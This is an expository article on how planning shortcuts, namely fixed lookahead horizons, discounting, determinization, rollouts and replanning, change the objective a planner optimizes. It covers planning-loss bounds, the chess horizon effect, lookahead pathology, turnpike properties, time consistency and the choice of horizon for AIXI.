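# How Short Horizons, Discounting, Determinization and Rollouts Change What a Planner Optimizes

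## Exact expected-utility planning and why planners simplify it

Planning means choosing actions by working out their likely consequences in a model of the world. The standard rule is to maximize expected utility, which means scoring how good each possible outcome is, averaging the scores weighted by probability, and choosing the action with the highest average. This is simple arithmetic for a single bet, but a task with many steps takes much more computation because each outcome leads to new choices, and each choice has its own possible outcomes. Programs that guide robots, play games or warn pilots of a collision therefore seldom do the full calculation. Instead, they look only a few steps ahead, discount distant rewards, treat chance outcomes as certain, or score an action by simulating what happens if a simple rule makes every later choice. These shortcuts save computing time, but they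 also change what the program maximizes, often without anyone writing down the new quantity.

### The full calculation

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

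Suppose a delivery robot at a depot has one parcel, and delivering it to the customer earns a reward of 10. The robot can climb the stairs, which delivers the parcel with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot permanently stuck with no reward. Or it can take the ramp, which has a reward of −1 and leads with equal probability to the lobby or a loading bay. From the lobby, the robot can deliver the parcel in one more step. At the loading bay, it can leave the parcel with a porter for a reward of 6 or go round to the lobby, which has a further reward of −1.

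A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "ramp at the depot, go round at the bay". The return is the sum of the rewards from one run of a policy. Chance makes the return vary from run to run, so planners compare policies by their average return. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward, and the value function gives this number for every state.

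The best policy here is easy to find by working backwards. The lobby has value 10. The bay has value 9, since going round (10 − 1) beats the porter's 6. The ramp therefore scores −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, the stairs score 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the robot should take the ramp. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman put this backward reasoning into one equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

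V(s) is the value of state s under the best possible policy. R(s, a) is the average immediate reward for taking action a in state s, which is −1 for the ramp and 8 for the stairs. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a leads to state s′, and Σ sums over all such states to give the average value of the next state. V(s′) is also calculated as if the robot will follow the best policy at every later step, which is why the bay enters at 9 and not at 6. Finally, maxₐ picks the action with the highest total.

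The remaining symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. A delivery ends soon, so γ can be 1 here, which leaves the rewards unchanged. In a task that never ends, the total reward can be infinite. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that researchers then use the average reward per step or a discounted sum.

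Often the planner cannot observe the state directly, which makes the problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Suppose the robot comes off the ramp and cannot tell the lobby from the bay. It then needs a belief, meaning a probability for each state given all past actions and observations. At first the belief is 0.5 for each place. If the camera reports "lobby" nine times in ten in the lobby and two times in ten in the bay, one such report raises the probability of the lobby to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) explains that a planner can discard the history and keep only the belief, because the belief contains everything in the history that bears on the choice. The planner can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP and apply Bellman's equation to them. It now averages over possible observations,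 each of which leads to an updated belief.

### What exactness costs

Dynamic programming can solve the equation by filling in a table of values for all states, working backwards from the last step. At each step, it considers every state, every action and every possible next state. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are each at most K, the work grows as K⁴, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026). For K = 100, that is a hundred million operations, which a modern computer can do quickly.

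The number of states makes exact planning difficult. A problem described by forty yes-or-no facts has 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) point out in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that just reading the transition table can take time proportional to the square of the number of states. Very long horizons also cause difficulty. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) reviews the result that finite-horizon planning in MDPs with unchanging transition probabilities is EXPTIME-hard, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This is consistent with the K⁴ figure because a horizon of a trillion steps adds only thirteen digits to the description but takes a trillion sweeps to work through.

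A planner can instead search forward from only the current state, without the table, branching on every action and every outcome. With 5 actions and 4 possible outcomes per action, each step multiplies the number of branches by 20. Ten steps give 20¹⁰ endpoints, about 10 trillion. A computer that evaluates a billion endpoints per second would take almost three hours to make this one decision, and 47 days if the search went twelve steps deep. *Online Planning*, a 2022 textbook chapter, gives the general worst case as the product of the number of states and the number of actions, raised to the power of the depth.

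Sampling removes part of this computation. Kearns, Mansour and Ng devised a planner that draws C random outcomes for each action instead of listing them all. They proved that the required C does not depend on the number of states, so the method works even when an action has millions of possible outcomes. But with k actions and H steps, the running time is still of the order (kC)ᴴ, and they also proved that no planner with only a simulator can avoid exponential growth in H on every problem. Their proof uses a tree with two actions per step and a single reward at a random endpoint. Until a simulated run reaches that endpoint, every run returns zero and gives no hint of where the reward is. At a depth of 30, there are about a billion endpoints. Real problems usually offer more guidance, but this isn't guaranteed.

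Partial observability makes exact planning much harder. Ross and colleagues describe an exact method that represents the value function over beliefs by linear pieces. At each further step, the possible number of pieces is raised to the power of the number of observations, then multiplied by the number of actions. With two actions and two observations, the count goes from 2 to 8, 128, 32,768 and then more than two billion at the fifth step, unless the program can prune pieces. In the general case, finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which nearly all complexity theorists believe rules out a fast algorithm, and infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable, so no algorithm solves them all. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) treats problems in which the planner also does not know which of several environments it faces, and the longest horizon its faster exact algorithm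 solved was still only seven steps.

### Four places to alter the equation

When solving Bellman's equation exactly takes too much computation, a designer can change the equation in four places. The example of the robot at the depot shows how each change affects the comparison between the ramp (true value 8.5) and the stairs (true value 8).

- The planner can cut off the sum after a fixed number of steps and give whatever lies beyond a value of zero or a rough estimate; with two steps and zero beyond, going round from the bay seems to earn nothing, and the ramp scores 7.
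- The planner can shrink later terms with a discount factor that the task itself does not contain; with γ = 0.9 the ramp scores 7.1.
- The planner can replace the average over outcomes, for instance by treating the likeliest outcome as certain, in which case the stairs score 10 and the ramp at most 9.
- The planner can replace the best future choices by a fixed policy, and if that policy always leaves the parcel with the porter, the ramp scores 7.

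All four planners climb the stairs, though the numbers were chosen to produce this result. If the stairs worked only six times in ten, their true value would be 6, and the planners that cut the sum, discount, or assume the porter would correctly take the ramp. The planner that treats the most likely outcome as certain would still climb the stairs.

In the tree with 20 branches per step, stopping after five steps leaves 3.2 million endpoints instead of 10 trillion. Treating every outcome as certain leaves 5¹⁰, or just under 10 million, at the full depth of ten, but the number still grows exponentially with depth. Following a fixed policy after the first action removes this exponential growth. By the formula in *Online Planning*, a hundred ten-step simulations for each pair of first action and outcome take 20,000 simulated steps. Discounting doesn't shrink a ten-step tree, but in long or endless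 tasks it keeps the total reward finite and makes remote rewards small enough to drop.

### Designer's objective, surrogate objective and planning loss

Two quantities are now in play. The designer's objective is the one by which people will finally judge the planner's behaviour, here the expected total reward of the delivery. The surrogate objective is the one that the simplified planner actually maximizes when it chooses an action. The two-step planner makes no error in its own terms: it compares 7 with 8 and correctly picks 8. It is simply maximizing reward over two steps, and nobody asked for that. (Whether such a surrogate amounts to a utility function in the strict sense is a separate matter.)

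Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) made a similar separation explicit in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They give the designer and the artificial agent separate reward functions and separate ways of adding up rewards, then score the agent only by the designer's. They observe that most researchers implicitly assume the two pairs are the same. In their framework, the designer chooses the agent's goals on purpose, whereas the shortcuts above introduce a second objective even when the designer has copied the reward faithfully, because they change how the planner adds up rewards, averages them or looks ahead.

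*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation horizon from the planning horizon. The evaluation horizon is part of the problem. It sets how far ahead rewards count in scoring a policy, and the planner's designer may not change it. The planning horizon is a setting of the algorithm, which the designer may choose freely. The paper expresses both as discount factors, γ_eval for evaluation and γ for planning. A discount that reflects a real interest rate, or a real chance that the task will end at any step, belongs to γ_eval, while one that an engineer adds so that the computation finishes belongs to γ.

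Planning loss measures the damage. It is the value of the best policy minus the value of the simplified planner's policy, with both values computed under the designer's objective. Jiang and colleagues take the largest such difference over all states:

planning loss = maxₛ | V(s; best policy) − V(s; planner's policy) |

Both values are calculated in the true environment with discount γ_eval, whatever model and discount the planner used to choose its policy. For the robot that climbs the stairs, the loss starting from the depot is 8.5 − 8 = 0.5, about 6 per cent of the optimal value.

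The measure depends only on the planner's choices, not on the accuracy of its estimates. The two-step planner undervalues the ramp by 1.5, which is three times its loss. If the stairs worked only six times in ten, it would still undervalue the ramp by 1.5 but lose nothing. A surrogate objective can therefore give very inaccurate values and still lead to the best choice, as long as it ranks the best action first.

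### Wrong reward, wrong model, simplified planner

An observer who only sees the robot on the stairs cannot tell what went wrong. The designer may have entered the ramp's penalty as 2 instead of 1, in which case an exact planner scores the ramp 7.5 and chooses the stairs. The reward may be right but the model may wrongly put the stairs' chance of success at 0.9, so that the stairs score 9 and the ramp 8.5. The reward and the model might also both be right, but the planner plans only two steps ahead.

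These faults need different remedies. More data improves the model but doesn't lengthen a short horizon. Lengthening the horizon takes more computing time, which won't correct a mistyped reward. If the problem is small enough to solve exactly, an engineer can run an exact planner with the same reward and model. If the robot now takes the ramp, the simplification caused the failure.

One experiment by Sorg and colleagues isolates the planner in a similar way. A simulated bird hunts for worms in three short corridors, sees the whole state, and receives the designer's reward of 1 per worm. From the least favourable position, the planner must look eight steps ahead to find any reward. With a lookahead of one to seven steps, the bird ate fewer worms than it would have under the best possible policy. With eight steps, it ate as many. The reward and the method of learning the model were the same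 throughout.

Errors in the model and simplifications in the planner can also offset each other. Suppose the stairs work nine times in ten, which makes climbing them the right choice, but the model assumes eight in ten. Exact planning on that model picks the ramp and loses 0.5. The two-step planner uses the same wrong model but undervalues the ramp, so it picks the stairs and loses nothing. The errors cancel by luck in this example, but Jiang and colleagues found that a shorter planning horizon often helps for systematic reasons when models are learned from scarce data.

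## Looking only a fixed number of steps ahead

A planner that cuts off Bellman's sum after H steps needs some number to stand for everything that comes later. H is the planner's horizon, and the number it uses is the terminal value. Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues, in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, write the resulting objective for simulated robots, and most planners of this kind use the same form:

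maximize E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r₍H₋₁₎ + γᴴ V̂(s_H) ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, E averages over chance outcomes, and s_H is the state where the lookahead stops. The terminal value V̂(s_H) estimates the total reward from that state onward. If the model were correct and V̂ were exact in every state, the planner would choose optimally at any horizon, even H = 1. So with a correct model, a short horizon can worsen the planner's choices only when V̂ has errors.

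Leaving V̂ out is the same as setting it to zero, so the planner ignores any reward after step H. Suppose a robot stands at a fork and can't turn back later. The left path gives a reward of 1 at step 2, the right path gives a reward of 10 at step 8, and there are no other rewards and no discount. With H = 5, left scores 1 and right scores 0, so the robot goes left and gets 1 instead of 10. It makes the same choice with H = 6 and H = 7, so a designer who lengthens the horizon one step at a time sees no benefit until H = 8, when the robot switches to the right path.

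Any terminal value above 1 on the right path would prevent this mistake, provided the estimate on the left is zero.

If the task involves costs, a terminal value of zero is too optimistic rather than too pessimistic. Suppose servicing a machine costs 3 and prevents a breakdown at step 8 that would cost 20. A planner with H = 5 scores the service at −3 and skipping it at 0, so it skips the service. If it replans at every step, the breakdown comes within its horizon at step 4, but this helps only if servicing the machine then can still prevent the breakdown.

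### How much a wrong terminal value can cost

Suppose V̂ is wrong by at most ε in any state. The terminal value enters the objective multiplied by γᴴ, so the planner's score for any first action is wrong by at most γᴴε. At worst, the planner underrates the best action by this amount and overrates another action by the same amount, and so gives up 2γᴴε by choosing the wrong one. It can make such a mistake at every later step too, with each loss discounted by its delay:

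planning loss ≤ 2γᴴε (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γᴴε / (1 − γ)

The same result follows from a bound for one-step planners. Lowrey and colleagues give that bound as 2γε/(1 − γ) and note that in some MDPs the loss is exactly this large. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that H-step lookahead is one-step lookahead with the next state's value computed by solving an (H − 1)-step problem. Solving that problem shrinks the error from ε to γᴴ⁻¹ε, and substituting the smaller error into the one-step bound gives the formula above.

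With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. If ε = 1, the bound at H = 5 is 11.8, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds that maximum, but at H = 20 it falls to 2.4. Looking further ahead helps much less when future rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the most a policy can earn is 100, and the bound is 190 at five steps, 164 at twenty and still 73 at a hundred. Lowrey and colleagues also note that without a terminal value, ε can be as large as the highest reward divided by 1 − γ. For γ = 0.9 that is 10, and the bound then stays above 1 until the horizon reaches 51 steps.

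Some papers print a smaller bound, with 1 − γᴴ in the denominator. Lowrey and colleagues do so even though their planner plans again after every action. The proof in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gets this bound by assuming that the planner carries out all H steps before planning again, so the terminal error enters only once every H steps. For H = 20 and γ = 0.9, this gives 0.28 instead of 2.4. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates the bound with added terms for errors in the model and for an optimizer that fails to find the best H-step plan, and the factor γᴴ does not reduce the optimizer term.

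### The horizon effect

These figures are worst cases and do not describe what the mistakes look like. Chess programs gave the first clear examples. A chess program searches a fixed number of plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side), then scores the final position with a static evaluation function, mainly by counting pieces. This score is its terminal value. In a one-ply search, a queen that captures a defended rook appears to win a rook, because the search stops before the opponent takes the queen.

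Programmers already knew about this problem and had added a quiescence search, which follows captures beyond the normal depth until the position is calm. The computer scientist Hans Berliner showed that this was not enough. He named the remaining problem the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and divided it into a negative and a positive form in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974).

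In the negative form of the horizon effect, a program delays a loss until it falls beyond the search depth. In Berliner's example, a program searching three plies has a bishop that is about to be trapped. If the bishop retreats, the opponent advances a pawn, and the quiescence search finds that the bishop is lost. The program then tries a pawn advance that threatens a knight. The opponent takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, which uses up the three plies. The opponent's trapping move lies beyond the normal search, and the quiescence search doesn't consider it because it isn't a capture. The program therefore scores the line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop.

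On the next turn the bishop is still in danger, and the program can delay its loss again by trading a rook for one of the opponent's bishops. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1, a bishop 3 and a rook 5, the program loses 1 point on the first delay and 2 on the second, then loses the bishop anyway, for a total of 6 instead of 3. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

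In the positive form, the program takes a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. If White advances it at once, Black has to give up a knight for it. If White first makes two bishop moves, which Black cannot stop, the pawn can become a queen without Black getting that trade. This line takes more than three plies, so the program takes the knight, much as the robot at the fork takes the reward of 1.

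The horizon effect occurs only when the position is still unsettled where the search stops. The negative form also requires a delaying move that loses less than the threat would. Searching deeper reveals that threat but still misses others just beyond the new depth. Some programs of the time extended their preferred line by two plies to check that a danger had really gone. Berliner objected that this catches only threats that take one move to carry out.

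### When deeper search decides worse

Searching deeper does not always improve decisions, even on average, though most researchers had assumed it did. Dana Nau's *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982) describes an infinite class of game trees where it doesn't, a phenomenon called lookahead pathology. This is consistent with the bound above, which limits the worst loss but doesn't guarantee that the actual loss falls with each added step. These games also have no discount, so γ = 1 and the factor γᴴ never shrinks.

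Searching deeper can make a planner's evaluation of a position less accurate. Suppose all ten moves in a position lose, and the evaluation function misjudges one position in ten, independently of the others. A search one ply deeper takes the best of ten evaluations, so it scores the position as a win if even one of them is wrong. This happens 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when the function is applied directly to the position. If exactly one of the ten moves wins, however, the deeper search is wrong only about 4 per cent of the time. The effect of depth therefore depends on how often each kind of position occurs and on whether the errors are independent. In ordinary chess, a player who is a queen down is still a queen down after most moves, so evaluations of neighbouring positions tend to be right or wrong together.

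Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought the competing explanations together in *When is it better not to look ahead?*. They found pathology strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity in value between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function that gives only a few distinct scores. It was not widespread in real games, but it occurred in some parts of chess and in variants of kalah. Bulitko et al. (2003) showed in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* that deeper lookahead can also lead to worse actions in single-agent problems, even when the estimates of remaining cost are consistent with one another and never too high.

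Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind the Go program AlphaGo, adds another cause. Its most common version, UCT, chooses moves by their average result so far plus a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to the tree, evaluates it, and includes the result in the averages along the path. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested UCT on artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. They varied the critical rate, which is the probability that a move other than the designated best one turns a winning position into a losing one. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 search iterations.

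With a critical rate of 1, more search eventually made decisions worse for every branching factor, evaluation method and exploration bonus Nguyen and Ramanujan tried. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and large exploration bonuses, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. They also proved that at a critical rate of 1, pathology can occur even if UCT evaluates every position perfectly. The proof requires an exploration constant of roughly 230,000 for a search of 10,000 positions, but much smaller constants were often enough in the experiments.

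Averaging causes this, because a search that spreads its effort evenly mostly averages over deep positions, which barely distinguish the winning move from the losing one. By their formulas, in a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, all the positions one ply below the winning move are wins, compared with half of those below the losing move. The shares are 75 and 62.5 per cent three plies below, and 69 and 66 per cent five plies below.

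Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9, but left open whether UCT shows the pathology in real applications. They recommended that users plot decision quality against search effort before relying on UCT.

### Overshooting in TwoRoom

A better model can also lead to worse plans when the objective depends heavily on the terminal value. LeWorldModel (Maes et al., 2026) learns to turn camera images into lists of numbers and to predict how an action changes those numbers. In TwoRoom, one of its test environments, a point moves through two rooms joined by a door. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, independently rebuilt the system and compared three trained models on the same fifty starting points and goals.

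The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, samples new sequences around them and repeats. Each plan has five blocks of five steps, and the planner carries out all of it before planning again. A plan's score depends only on the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, so in the notation above, every r is zero and only V̂ contributes to the score.

Singh measured prediction error for a single block relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves, so lower is better and 1 equals the baseline. The last column gives the average final distance from the goal in runs with goals 100 steps ahead and 50 steps allowed. The arena is about 192 units across.

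| Model | Prediction error | Goal 25 steps ahead, 50 allowed | Goal 100 ahead, 50 allowed | Goal 100 ahead, 150 allowed | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 40.5 |
| Released LeWorldModel | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% | 111.1 |

Success rose with model accuracy for the near goals, which a single plan can reach. For the far goals, the least accurate model, an early version, did best by a wide margin. Extra time raised its success by 26 percentage points but hardly helped the two more accurate models. With 50 steps allowed, those two ended farther from the goal than random movement did, because they travelled too far rather than stalling.

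Singh suggests that plans' scores differ more under an accurate model, so the optimizer settles on nearly maximal actions. A cost that applies only at the end of the horizon doesn't penalize large movements along the way. With a vaguer model, the scores differ less and the optimizer chooses more moderate actions.

Singh did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete, since a plan that ends beyond the goal should score badly if the model predicts its endpoint correctly. A model that is accurate over one block may not be accurate over five. The real cause could be that the two models that overshot used three past frames as input, while the early version used one. Each model also came from a single training run. Still, the experiment shows that choosing among these three models by prediction error would have meant rejecting the best one for distant goals.

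### When a short horizon costs little

Adding the same number to every terminal value changes no decision, because the score of every H-step plan rises equally. A terminal value of zero is therefore harmless if all states are about equally good to end up in. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), looked for properties of this kind in problems where the planner's model is accurate. Two of them are simple to state:

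- Value-function variation, κ, is the largest difference in optimal value between any two states.
- Action variation, δ, measures how much the choice of action can change where the agent goes next. For two actions in the same state, add up the absolute differences between their probabilities of reaching each next state; δ is the largest such sum. It runs from 0, where actions have no influence on the next state, to 2, where two actions can lead to entirely different states.

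For a planner with a fixed cut-off and no terminal value, a small κ tightens the earlier bound. Setting V̂ to the midpoint of the range of true values leads to the same choices as setting it to zero, and the midpoint is wrong by at most κ/2. The loss is therefore at most γᴴκ/(1 − γ).

The bound of Jiang, Singh and Tewari covers a planner that shortens its horizon by using a discount factor γ smaller than the one used to judge it, γ_eval. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate it in this form:

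planning loss ≤ (δ/2) κ (γ_eval − γ) / [ (1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ_eval(1 − δ/2)) ]

Here κ is computed with the planner's discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.9 and γ_eval = 0.99, the planning and evaluation horizons are about 10 and 100 steps. If rewards are at most 1 and κ = 0.5, the loss is at most 4.5 even when δ is 2, compared with a largest possible total reward of 100. Reducing δ to 0.1 lowers the bound only to 3.8, and reducing δ to 0.01 lowers it to 1.5. Small influences on the next state add up over a long evaluation horizon, so δ has to be very small to lower the bound much.

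If δ is exactly zero, the planner loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system in which today's recommendation has no effect on how people respond to later ones. (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan's effective horizon, a related measure, counts the steps of lookahead that a problem requires.)

Engineers who control chemical plants, power grids and buildings usually use model predictive control, which plans H steps, applies the first action and plans again. They often rely on a different condition, called the turnpike property. A control problem has this property if the optimal plan stays close to one steady state for all but a limited number of steps, and this limit doesn't grow with the horizon. The name comes from the American word for a toll motorway. On most long drives, the best route joins the motorway early and leaves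 it late, so the first few turns hardly depend on the exact destination.

*The turnpike property in nonlinear optimal control* (2019) uses a stronger version, the turnpike inequality. For a plan of length T, the distance from the steady state at time t, counting both the state and the control, is at most

K (e^(−μt) + e^(−μ(T−t)))

where K and μ are positive constants that do not depend on T. The first term is the influence of the starting point and the second is the influence of the end. With K = 1, μ = 0.5 and T = 40, the distance halfway through is below 0.0001. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) explains that what happens at the end of the plan therefore has almost no effect on its early actions, and that model predictive control can come close to the optimum under suitable conditions.

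For example, a heating controller might plan 24 hours ahead with a terminal value of zero. Its plan lets the building cool in the last few hours, because warmth left at the end adds nothing to the plan's value. But the controller carries out only the first hour before making a new plan, so it never reaches the cooling phase. If it carried out each plan in full, the building would go cold once a day.

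*Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions* (2019) uses the turnpike property to bound the average cost of controllers of this kind. The property follows from two assumptions, dissipativity and exponential reachability. Dissipativity roughly means that running the system away from its best steady state raises the cost in the long run. Exponential reachability means that the controller can bring the system to that steady state quickly enough. The robot at the fork has no such guarantee, because after one left turn it can never reach the reward of 10.

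## Replanning with a horizon that keeps moving

The heating controller's horizon moves forward each time it replans, so it carries out only the first step of each plan, and its overall behaviour may match none of them. This helps the heating controller because the bad part of each plan comes last and is never carried out. However, a planner with a moving horizon can also postpone the good part of its plans forever if that part comes last.

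### A prize that grows

Suppose a prize is worth 1 now and grows by 1 with each step of waiting. Taking it ends the task. The designer discounts by 0.9 per step, so waiting n steps earns (n + 1) × 0.9ⁿ. This value rises from 1 with no waiting to 3.28 after four steps and peaks at 3.87 after eight or nine steps, which tie exactly.

An engineer gives the planner a five-step window, so it compares taking the prize now with taking it at any of the next four steps. Because the window is short, the engineer leaves out the discount. The planner's first plan is to wait four steps and take a prize of 5, so it waits one step. The prize is now worth 2 and the window has moved, so the best plan is to wait four more steps and take 6. This repeats at every step, so the planner waits forever and earns 0. The planning loss is the full 3.87.

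If the planner carried out its first plan to the end, it would earn 3.28, or 85 per cent of the best possible value. A longer window doesn't help, because without a discount the planner waits forever with any window of two or more steps. With a one-step window, it takes the prize at once and earns 1. Restoring a discount factor of 0.9 inside the same five-step window makes the planner wait until the prize reaches 9 or 10, which earns the best possible value, 3.87.

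Replanning at every step is harmless here if the end date stays fixed. Suppose the planner has five chances to take the prize, and each step of waiting uses one up. After the first step it replans, finds that waiting three more steps for a prize of 5 is still best, and eventually takes it. But a fixed end date can still be a bad choice. With a hundred chances and no discount, the planner waits 99 steps for a prize of 100, which by then is worth only 0.003 to the designer.

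The prize doesn't have to grow without limit. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a prize worth 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, always below 1. An agent with a two-step window plans at every step to take the prize at the next one, so it never takes it. An agent that discounts by 0.9 per step waits twice and takes 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter add that game programs with a fixed search depth seldom behave this badly, presumably because few games reward delay like this.

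### Time consistency

A planner is time-consistent if it keeps to its earlier plan when it replans without new information. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a spending plan will stick to it. The answer depends on why the person weights dates differently. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is a birthday, its weight stays the same as it approaches, but if it matters less because it is far away, its weight changes.

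The weights in a moving window depend only on delay. At step 1, the planner gives a reward at step 5 a weight of 1 and a reward at step 6 a weight of 0. At step 2, it gives both a weight of 1. Waiting until step 6 therefore changes from worthless to the best option, even though the planner has no new information about the prize.

A planner can rule out such reversals in every problem only if the relative weight of two dates stays the same as they approach. If weights depend only on delay, each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor γ, so a reward d steps away has weight γᵈ. This is geometric discounting, which Strotz called the "harmony case". In the moving window, the factor is 1 for the first four steps of delay and then drops to 0.

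Lattimore and Hutter extended this result to planners whose weights can also depend on the date or on the planner's age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the planner at step k gives to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the planner is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for every t ≥ k

For an agent to keep to its plans, the weights it uses later must be its original weights multiplied by a common factor, which changes no decision. A moving window fails this test because a step outside the window has weight 0 and gets weight 1 once the window reaches it, and no multiple of 0 is 1. Any weights attached to fixed dates pass. One example in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) is power discounting, which gives step t a weight of 1/tᵝ with β above 1. An agent with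 these weights looks further ahead as it gets older but does not abandon its plans.

The table shows the growing prize under several kinds of weight. Steps start at 1, so the prize at step t is worth t.

| Weight at step k for a reward at step t | Time-consistent? | Takes the prize at | Worth to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if t is at most k + 4, otherwise 0 | No | Never | 0 |
| 1 if t is at most 5, otherwise 0 | Yes | Step 5 | 3.28 |
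| 1 if t is at most 100, otherwise 0 | Yes | Step 100 | 0.003 |
| 0.9ᵗ⁻ᵏ | Yes | Step 9 or 10 | 3.87 |
| 1/t² | Yes | Step 1 | 1 |

Consistency guarantees that the planner does what it planned, but the plan can still be a poor one by the designer's standard.

Small inconsistencies cause limited loss. Lattimore and Hutter bound this loss, measured by the first plan's weights, by adding up the differences between the weights the planner uses at different times. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of at most 1, and a moving window that cuts off everything beyond it, their bound for a fifty-step window is about 0.1, compared with a largest possible value of 9.9. For a five-step window, the bound exceeds the largest value the window could yield, so it guarantees nothing.

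*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulation that tested whether an agent would depart from its earlier plans. The agent had an exact model of its environment. At each step it could collect a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required choosing a different action six times in a row. It used a sampling-based search to plan up to ten steps ahead. With geometric discounting, the agent never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier.

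They also tried hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + κd). With κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 once more and then work towards the reward of 1,000. It never started, and earned 792 over 200 steps when 33,000 was possible. Discounting alone does not explain this, although it resembles the growing prize. By the printed formula, starting at once scores about 100 and waiting one step scores about 89, so an exact planner would have started. Errors in the search probably contributed.

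### The horizon of an ideal agent

Even with unlimited computing power, a designer has to choose the horizon, the period over which the agent adds up reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximizes expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal because no other agent has a higher expected reward under those weights. But *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a detailed account of AIXI, calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

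A system's lifetime is the right horizon if it is fixed and the designer knows it, but how long people run a system usually depends on how well it performs. Geometric discounting still requires someone to choose a time scale, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps for a discount factor γ.

An infinite horizon avoids that choice but can bring back endless waiting. In an example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent gets reward only on holiday, and must work √l days in a row to get l days off. With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent works for 10 days and rests for 100, while with a lifetime of 10,100 days, it works for 100 days before resting. As the lifetime grows without limit, the agent puts off its holiday indefinitely and gets no reward.

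Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls the moving horizon a "naive truncation" that can work in practice but can also make an agent keep changing its mind. He prefers reward weights that depend on the date and have a finite sum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) follows this approach, so the weight on the reward at a given step stays the same as the current step advances. Under some of these weightings, such as power discounting, the distance the agent looks ahead grows in proportion to its age. Moving the end date outwards as the agent ages is riskier, and *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* warns that an end date equal to the square of the current step can lead to very poor performance.

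Working approximations of AIXI have nevertheless gone back to the moving horizon. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) chooses actions by their expected reward over the next m steps, given its history so far. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* leaves open whether the choice of horizon is a central problem for planning in general or hardly matters once the horizon is long enough.

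### Planners that predict their own replanning

The planner that waits forever is naive, because it expects to follow its current plan. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to this mistake about the agent's own later actions. A sophisticated planner instead predicts what it will do when it replans, and chooses its present action accordingly.

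Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game with one player per step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step and evaluates the result using the weights that apply then. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy in which no player could do better by changing the action at its own step, given what the others will do.

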